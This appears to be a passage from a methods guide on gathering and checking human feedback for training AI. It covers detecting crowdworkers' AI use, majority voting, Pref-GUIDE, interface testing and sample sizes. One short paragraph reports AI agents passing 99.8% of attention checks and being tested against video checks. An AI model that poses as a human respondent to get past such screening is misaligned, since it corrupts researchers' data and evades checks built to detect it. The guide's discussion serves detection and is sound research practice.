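*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each reported by 28 of the 44. Others noticed answers that were too similar across workers. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

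Most of these signs disappear when raters only choose between A and B, because a click has no writing style. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a test for this case in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The developer has an AI judge the same pairs of answers, then checks whether two raters' choices are still related among pairs where the AI made the same choice. For example, when the AI picks the left answer, two honest raters will sometimes both reject it because they noticed the same flaw. Two raters who copy the AI and change a few answers at random will reject the same answer only by chance. The test catches this low-effort copying, but it could miss raters who share an AI that makes different choices from the developer's.

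Standard attention questions no longer help much. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a fairly simple AI agent passed 99.8% of them. A video-based check worked better in a study described in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), where 98% of Prolific respondents passed but only 17% of AI agents did. Agents improve quickly, so a developer should test any such check against current agents before relying on it.

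The problem may be smaller than these figures suggest. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) supports this, but it also reports that these submissions are routinely approved. A tool can forbid AI use, block known agent browsers and flag anyone who copies text from the screen, as the distress study did. None of this stops someone from photographing the screen with a phone. Fast answers and copying are weak evidence on their own, so they should lead to a closer look rather than a refusal to pay.

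### What voting adds

If three raters judge the same pair, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are. For raters with accuracy *p* who make independent mistakes:

majority accuracy = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

People using the plain display in the DxHF study were 61.6% accurate. At that accuracy, a majority vote of three raters who err independently would be right 67.1% of the time (all three would be right 23.4% of the time, and exactly two 43.7%). One person using the DxHF display reached 66.3%, so the better display improves accuracy almost as much as adding two raters. It added 18 seconds to each judgement, so it takes less human time than adding two raters if a plain judgement takes more than nine seconds. A majority vote of three raters using the better display would be about 74% accurate.

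Voting isn't always the best use of three judgements, even when mistakes are independent. By the measure used earlier for A-or-B answers, judging three different pairs once each gives about 0.12 bits in total, while a majority vote of three judgements on one pair gives 0.09. OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible. Voting makes more sense for test sets, where each label has to be right, or when new items are scarce.

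Majority voting helps less when raters make the same mistakes. If the three raters are all right or all wrong together on half the pairs, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. If everyone misses the same hidden fault in a quarter of the pairs, adding more votes cannot raise accuracy above 75%. Voting also helps less when two of the three raters consult the same AI.

In practice, majority voting helps less than the formula predicts. In the 2020 project, taking the majority vote of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. It would have reached 81% if the raters' errors had been independent and the researchers' judgments had been a perfect reference. The shortfall is probably due partly to raters making the same mistakes and partly to flaws in the reference, since the researchers often disagreed among themselves.

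### Pref-GUIDE: comparing scores from the same few seconds

*Pref-GUIDE*, by Zhengran Ji and Boyuan Chen, repairs live scores after people have given them. It uses recordings of the 50 people in the GUIDE study, who often gave very different scores to near-identical moments far apart in a session. The researchers think people's expectations rose as the agent learned, so they praised wandering around the maze early on and criticised it later. A reward model trained to predict the raw scores is then given different targets for the same behaviour.

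The individual version turns each person's scores into comparisons:

1. It takes ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, and assumes that the person's standard stayed the same during that time.
2. It compares every score with every other, which gives 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score wins.
3. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, it records a tie. On GUIDE's scale from −1 to 1, scores of 0.40 and 0.46 tie, while 0.40 beats 0.20.
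4. It moves the window along, repeats the process and trains a Bradley-Terry reward model for that person.

If a trainer becomes 0.5 points stricter over ten minutes, both scores in a pair drop by almost the same amount, and the comparison hardly changes. STEADY also treats scores as relative, but it sorts them into good and bad instead of comparing neighbours. The 45 pairs come from only ten scores, so they aren't independent. Misjudging the reaction delay also matters more here, because a two-second error is large within a five-second window.

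The voting version adds a second stage, in which all 50 personal reward models compare each pair of clips and the software averages their votes into a label between 0 and 1. If 40 of the 50 models rate the first clip higher, the label is roughly 0.8. A new reward model learns from these labels and guides the agent after the people have left.

The researchers tested both versions on GUIDE's three tasks, starting from agents that people had already guided for five or ten minutes. The agents then trained without people for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the two mazes. With feedback from the 15 people who had scored best on the cognitive tests, the individual version beat GUIDE's stand-in network on every task. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, because comparing nearby scores can't correct poor feedback.

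The voting version did best with both groups. In both mazes, it beat a reward that experts had designed around distance and exploration. It did about as well with all 50 people as with the top 15, so a developer may not need to select raters by ability.

Further tests support the design, since results got worse when the researchers removed either the short window or the ties. Keeping the share of votes worked better than recording only which side had the majority. Training one model on everybody's comparisons did better than voting in Bowling, but voting did better in both mazes. This last comparison matters most because both methods used feedback from all 50 people, whereas the individual version used only one person's.

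The people with the lowest cognitive scores supplied about 30% of the winning votes, in line with their share of the group. The researchers take this as a sign of balanced influence, but it doesn't show that each group's feedback was equally good, because 50 models voting at random would produce the same split. The method also hasn't run live with new raters, and a small project may not have 50 people.

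### When a vote erases a legitimate view

Pooling feedback suits a maze because everyone wants the agent to find the treasure. It is riskier when raters want different things. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer blunt advice and 30 prefer gentle advice. A majority label records that blunt advice is better. A label of 0.7 preserves the disagreement, but the reward model still scores blunt advice higher, so a policy that maximises the reward may give it to everyone. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diversity can fail this way if they end up selecting a single target.

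One alternative is to train a reward model for each group, or let users choose. Another is to protect whichever group does worst. If the 70 people score blunt advice 9 and gentle advice 5, while the other 30 score them 2 and 8, blunt advice has the higher average, 6.9 to 5.9. But the lowest group score is 2 for blunt advice and 5 for gentle, so protecting the worst-off group means choosing gentle advice. This gives a minority great power over the result, and it assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's. Agreement statistics can't settle which rule to use, because that is a decision about fairness.

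A rater who disagrees with the majority may be right. If only one of three raters notices that an answer gives the wrong drug dose, a majority vote discards the most valuable judgement. The tool can include an optional field for a short reason and send split votes on factual questions to an expert.

Quality filters can remove minority views before the ratings are combined. The November study of AI judges excluded one of its six annotators because that person's agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the rest. A gap this small could reflect different taste as easily as poor work. A safer rule is to exclude raters for failing items with a right answer or for contradicting themselves on easy items, but never for disagreement alone.

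### From symptom to remedy

Several of these symptoms can appear together, and the matches between them, their causes and the remedies are partly judgement calls.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One rater contradicts earlier answers on easy items | Tiredness or haste | Suggest a break; review the work since the last good check |
| Most raters contradict themselves on the same items | The items are too close, or nobody has a view | Choose clearer pairs; drop items such as greetings |
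| Raters repeat their own answers but disagree with each other | Different readings of the question, or different values | Ask for explanations; reword the question, or model the groups separately |
| High agreement, but low accuracy on known answers | A shared bias, or a fault the display hides | Change the display or instructions; extra votes won't help |
| High agreement, but low kappa | Nearly every item gets the same answer | Add more varied items; check agreement on the rare answer |
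| Most disagreements set a tie against a choice | Raters have different ideas of "about the same" | Define a tie and give examples |
| Scores for the same old clips change over time | Drift | Show the reference examples again; compare only scores given close together |
| Some raters score everything higher than others | Personal scales | Rescale each person's scores, or ask for comparisons |
| Impossibly fast answers and failed known-answer items | Guessing | Pause the rater's work and set aside the affected answers |
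| Two raters' answers are related only through an AI's labels | Copying from an AI | Check with a video task or a call before discarding anything |
| Low accuracy with no pattern in the mistakes | Random error | Collect more labels, improve the display or vote on the items that matter most |

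## Testing the interface before relying on it

Many remedies for poor feedback change the interface, but a change that looks sensible can make the feedback worse. A developer can test a change in three steps, each more expensive than the last: a small pilot, a controlled comparison of the old and new versions, and separate training runs on the data from each version.

### A pilot with people thinking aloud

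In the pilot, five to eight people from the intended population use the new version and say what they are looking at, what they think each button does and why they chose an answer. The researcher stays quiet unless someone is stuck. Some pairs should contain a planted difficulty, such as a mug that tips over at the edge of the picture. If a rater misses it, their commentary often shows whether they were looking elsewhere or saw it and thought it didn't matter. The developer fixes the worst problems after every two or three people and stops when new people no longer run into serious problems.

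A pilot can't show that the new version is more accurate. Five people judging ten pairs each give 50 judgements, which leaves an uncertainty of about 13 percentage points either way. Talking while judging also slows people down, so their times aren't very useful.

A few more people should then complete the whole planned session in silence, because the study can have faults as well as the interface. Muslimani and Taylor started their user study with a swinging pendulum, found the task too simple and added a harder one partway through. Kharyal and colleagues introduced their workload questionnaire after three of their eight participants had finished, so the low workload they report comes from five people at most.

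### The controlled comparison

A comparison of two interface versions needs raters like those who will do the real work, randomly assigned either to use one version or to use both in a particular order. Both versions should use the same items, question and onboarding, so that only the interface differs.

The developer should choose one main measure before the test. If two interfaces are equally good and the developer compares them on six unrelated measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 26% chance that at least one measure will show a statistically significant difference.

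Researchers also need to fix the rules for excluding raters in advance. Shi and colleagues excluded anyone who took less than ten seconds per response, which was reasonable in their study because everyone used both versions of the interface. If each version were tested on a separate group, the same rule could remove more people from the group with the quicker interface, leaving raters who were unusually careful.

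### How many judgements it takes

Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise in label accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3%, the difference in the main DxHF study. Power is the chance that a study will detect a real difference of a given size, and 80% is the usual target. For two separate sets of independent judgements, the number needed for each interface is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

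Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.237 + 0.223) / 0.047², or about 1,630 judgements per interface. Detecting a smaller gain takes far more judgements, about 4,060 per interface for a rise of 3 points.

Shi and colleagues collected 800 judgements per interface, which gave them roughly an even chance of detecting a gain of 4.7 points, the size they found. A study with so little power tends to reach significance when chance has inflated the measured gain, so the true gain may well be smaller.

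The formula also assumes that every judgement is independent, and judgements from one person are not. Someone who has misread the question will get many pairs wrong for the same reason, so their fiftieth answer adds less than a new person's first. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

In this setting, *m* is the number of judgements per person and *ρ* is the correlation between judgements from the same person. In education research *ρ* is mostly between 0 and 0.2. With a *ρ* of 0.05, the example becomes:

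| Judgements per person | Design effect | Judgements per interface | People per interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 1,960 | 393 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 3,190 | 160 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 5,640 | 113 |
| 200 | 10.95 | 17,900 | 90 |

Increasing the number of judgements per person from 50 to 200 more than triples the total work but reduces the number of people needed by only 23. The study needs at least 82 people per interface, however long each person works.

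Treating grouped observations as independent can make a result look much more certain than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows this for language model tests that ask several questions about the same passage. In one case, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

### Letting each person use both versions

If everyone uses both versions, differences in how careful people are affect both equally and cancel out. With 20 judgements on each version and a *ρ* of 0.05, separate groups would need 320 people in total, while 78 could be enough if everyone uses both. The figure of 78 is a best case because it assumes that the new version helps everyone equally. If it helps some people and confuses others, the study needs more people.

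When the same people use both versions, they carry over what they learn. Someone who has seen collisions marked on the new screen may start looking for them on the old one, which makes the old screen look better than it is. Half the people should start with each version, and the developer should check whether the first sessions alone show the same result. If the new version includes a lesson, separate groups are safer because people who have taken the lesson will still remember it when they use the old version.

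It is usually better to give each person different pairs on each version and rotate the pairs between people. Raters who see the same pair twice may remember their first answer and repeat it, which hides a real difference between the versions. If people do judge the same pairs on both versions, only the judgements that are right on one and wrong on the other help to tell the versions apart. If a fifth of judgements change in this way, about 710 repeated judgements would be enough before correcting for *ρ*. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains how to calculate such figures with the free program G*Power.

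The test also needs enough different pairs. Suppose the gain from a new interface varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 10 points. With ten pairs, as in the DxHF study, the choice of pairs alone gives the average gain a standard error of 3.2 points. A gain of 4.7 points could then be a fluke of those ten pairs, however many people judged them. With 100 pairs, the standard error falls to 1 point. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people responding to 40 items. This is a sensible starting point for comparing rating times, though comparing accuracy may require more observations.

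### A training run on each set of data

The last step is to train a model on the data from each version of the interface and compare the results. The two datasets should represent equal rater time, not equal numbers of answers. If a judgement takes 30 seconds on the old version and 48 on the new one, 100 hours of rating produces 12,000 answers on the old version and 7,500 on the new one.

The first run should use the same recorded clips for both versions of the interface. Once policies start learning from the answers, they produce different behaviour, and the two groups of raters no longer judge the same clips. A live run can follow if the new version does well.

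Training results also vary by chance. If the standard deviation of final scores between runs is 20% of the average, a developer needs about 63 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement. That is feasible for a simulated robot but not for a large language model, where the developer will have to rely more on the accuracy of the reward model. When a task needs few answers from raters, the developer can train separate agents for each person. Kharyal and colleagues trained five reward models on each participant's ratings and an agent on each reward model, so their results reflect differences between people as well as chance.

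### Which measure should decide

These measures are in order of weight, because the ones at the top are closest to what the developer wants:

| Measure | How to take it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the trained policy | A hidden true score, or ratings by new people who don't know which version produced it | A few lucky runs |
| Accuracy of the reward model on unseen judgements | The share it predicts correctly, on one test set for both versions | A bias in the test set counts as accuracy |
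| Label accuracy | The share of answers that match a reference | The reference may be wrong, or the pairs may teach little |
| Rater time | Median seconds per judgement | Careless answers are fast |
| Workload | A standard questionnaire, such as the NASA Task Load Index | A short test doesn't show how tired people get in a day's work |
| Satisfaction | Ratings of the tool, and whether people return | People may like a display that chooses for them |

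The test set for the reward model should be labeled by careful people with plenty of time and a plain display, rather than collected through either version of the interface. If a new interface leads everyone to choose the longer answer, a reward model can learn that rule perfectly and will then predict nearly every new choice made through the same interface.

The measures often conflict. DxHF made people more accurate but slower. The groupwise tool trained better robots in most sessions, although its users found comparing pairs easier.

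Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, analysed about 280,000 judgements from 2,033 people who compared clips of a simulated robot learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair, and the most common answer became its label. The crowd's labels were compared with those of a simulated rater that always chose the clip with the higher true score. In the first round, the two sets of labels for running matched only 58% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet agents trained on each set did about equally well, so label accuracy alone would have understated how useful the crowd's labels were.

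Agreement was no better as a guide. Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least and 100 random ones. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward:

| Training pairs | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

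Random pairs worked clearly better for walking than the pairs people agreed on most, perhaps because people agree most on obvious pairs, which teach the reward model little. A developer who chose an interface because it produced high agreement could end up with a worse robot.

When measures conflict, the higher-ranked one should normally take priority if the study measured it precisely enough. Two training runs that slightly favour the old version shouldn't outweigh a large, clear gain in label accuracy. A serious rise in workload is also a reason to wait, because the harm may appear only after weeks of work.

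### What simulated raters can and can't show

The review by Muslimani and Taylor found that fewer than half of 45 studies had tested their algorithms on people other than the authors, and only about nine had included non-experts. Their list shows 22 studies with outside participants, though one paper appears under both "yes" and "no", so the share is close to half. Eighteen of the 22 are listed with a number of participants, and the median is 19. None described its participants in enough detail to show whom the results might apply to. The review covered work from 2012 to 2024 and excluded papers that had appeared only as preprints.

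The other studies relied on simulated raters, which give similar ratings to clips with similar scores. The eight human participants in the 2026 study by Kharyal and colleagues often rated such clips differently. Some of these differences may be mistakes, and others may reflect qualities that the score doesn't measure.

Even so, robot arms trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones. This is encouraging for that training method, but the study provides little evidence about novices giving live feedback, because seven of the eight participants had a background in computing or AI and all of them rated recorded clips.

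Metcalf and colleagues also found that simulated and human labels led to similar results until the last round of feedback, 190,000 steps into a run of 500,000. After that, the standing robot trained on simulated labels averaged 0.96 of the ideal score, against 0.61 for the one trained on human labels. The researchers think people struggle to give useful guidance once the behaviour is close to the target. The comparison favours simulation, because the same formula produced both the simulated labels and the robots' scores. But few projects can afford 50 votes per pair, so their human labels would be noisier than these.

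Simulated raters are still useful for work that doesn't depend on how people see and think:

- **Checking the software.** If an agent can't learn from perfect answers, the developer should fix that before recruiting anyone.
- **Narrowing the options.** Tung and colleagues dropped a fourth method from their user study because it had performed much like one of the others in simulation. This kept the sessions short enough to avoid tiring people.
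- **Testing known faults.** *B-Pref* (2021) includes simulated raters that skip questions, call ties or make mistakes. Training methods often did poorly when answers could be wrong. A developer can measure error rates and delays in a pilot and build them into the simulation.

A simulation can't show whether a person will notice a collision or understand a button. Before testing DxHF on people, Shi and colleagues had a language model score the claims in each answer, and some versions of the simulation ignored claims of low relevance. The real screen shows those claims in paler text that people can still read. The simulation therefore tested the idea of comparing claims rather than the display. Kaufmann and colleagues note that simulated feedback also leaves out fatigue, distraction, misunderstandings and irregular working speeds.

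### Open tools for running a test

*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes a free tool for comparing kinds of feedback. Researchers can switch five kinds on or off: ratings, comparisons or rankings, corrections, demonstrations, and descriptions of important features. The rating slider can have two values or many, and raters rank clips by dragging them into order. The software chooses which clips to show, converts every answer to a common format and passes it to a reward model. It can also log everything raters do on the screen, so researchers can later look for hesitation or changed answers.

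*RLHF-Blender* can train an agent during the session, but Metz and colleagues prefer recorded clips because live training needs careful synchronisation. Recorded clips also make comparisons fairer. But they can't show how raters respond to an agent that is learning from their feedback, so a tool for live feedback also needs to be tested with live training.

Two newer tools cover more of the interaction between people and agents. *SHARPIE* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025) is a general framework for experiments that include learning from feedback, asking for preferences and teamwork. *NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, 2025) is a Python library for running reinforcement learning environments as online experiments. Its case studies involve people playing games or working with an AI, so a team studying ratings may have to add its own controls.

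For the analysis, a developer can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library that calculates sample sizes, accounts for grouped observations and corrects for testing several differences at once. It was designed for comparing language models, so the developer has to specify which judgements came from the same person.

### A checklist for published claims

Few published studies meet all these standards, but a weak study can still be informative if the reader knows where it is weak. These questions cover the most common problems:

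1. **Who gave the feedback?** "Human feedback" can come from the researchers themselves. The ten people who tested the groupwise tool all had experience of reinforcement learning.
2. **Did anything else differ between the versions?** FARPLS chose its own pairs, so its raters may have had easier ones.
3. **Could raters see the answer?** Cao and colleagues displayed each clip's true score.
4. **How many people and how many items were there?** A thousand judgements can come from ten people, or concern only ten pairs.
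5. **Did the analysis allow for repeated judgements from one person?** If not, the result is less certain than the paper suggests.
6. **Where did the reference answers come from?** Matching earlier crowdworkers is not the same as being right.
7. **How many people did the researchers exclude, and when did they set the rule?** A result from the best half of the recruits may not apply to the rest.
8. **Did anyone train a policy on the data?** If not, a gain in accuracy or consistency may make no difference to the system.
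9. **Does "no significant difference" come from a tiny sample?** Muslimani and Taylor found none between participants with and without a computing background and called this encouraging for non-experts. But on the pendulum task, agents trained by people without that background averaged 328 points, compared with 642 for the others. With only seven participants on that task, even a gap this large could be chance, and the test could easily have missed a real one.
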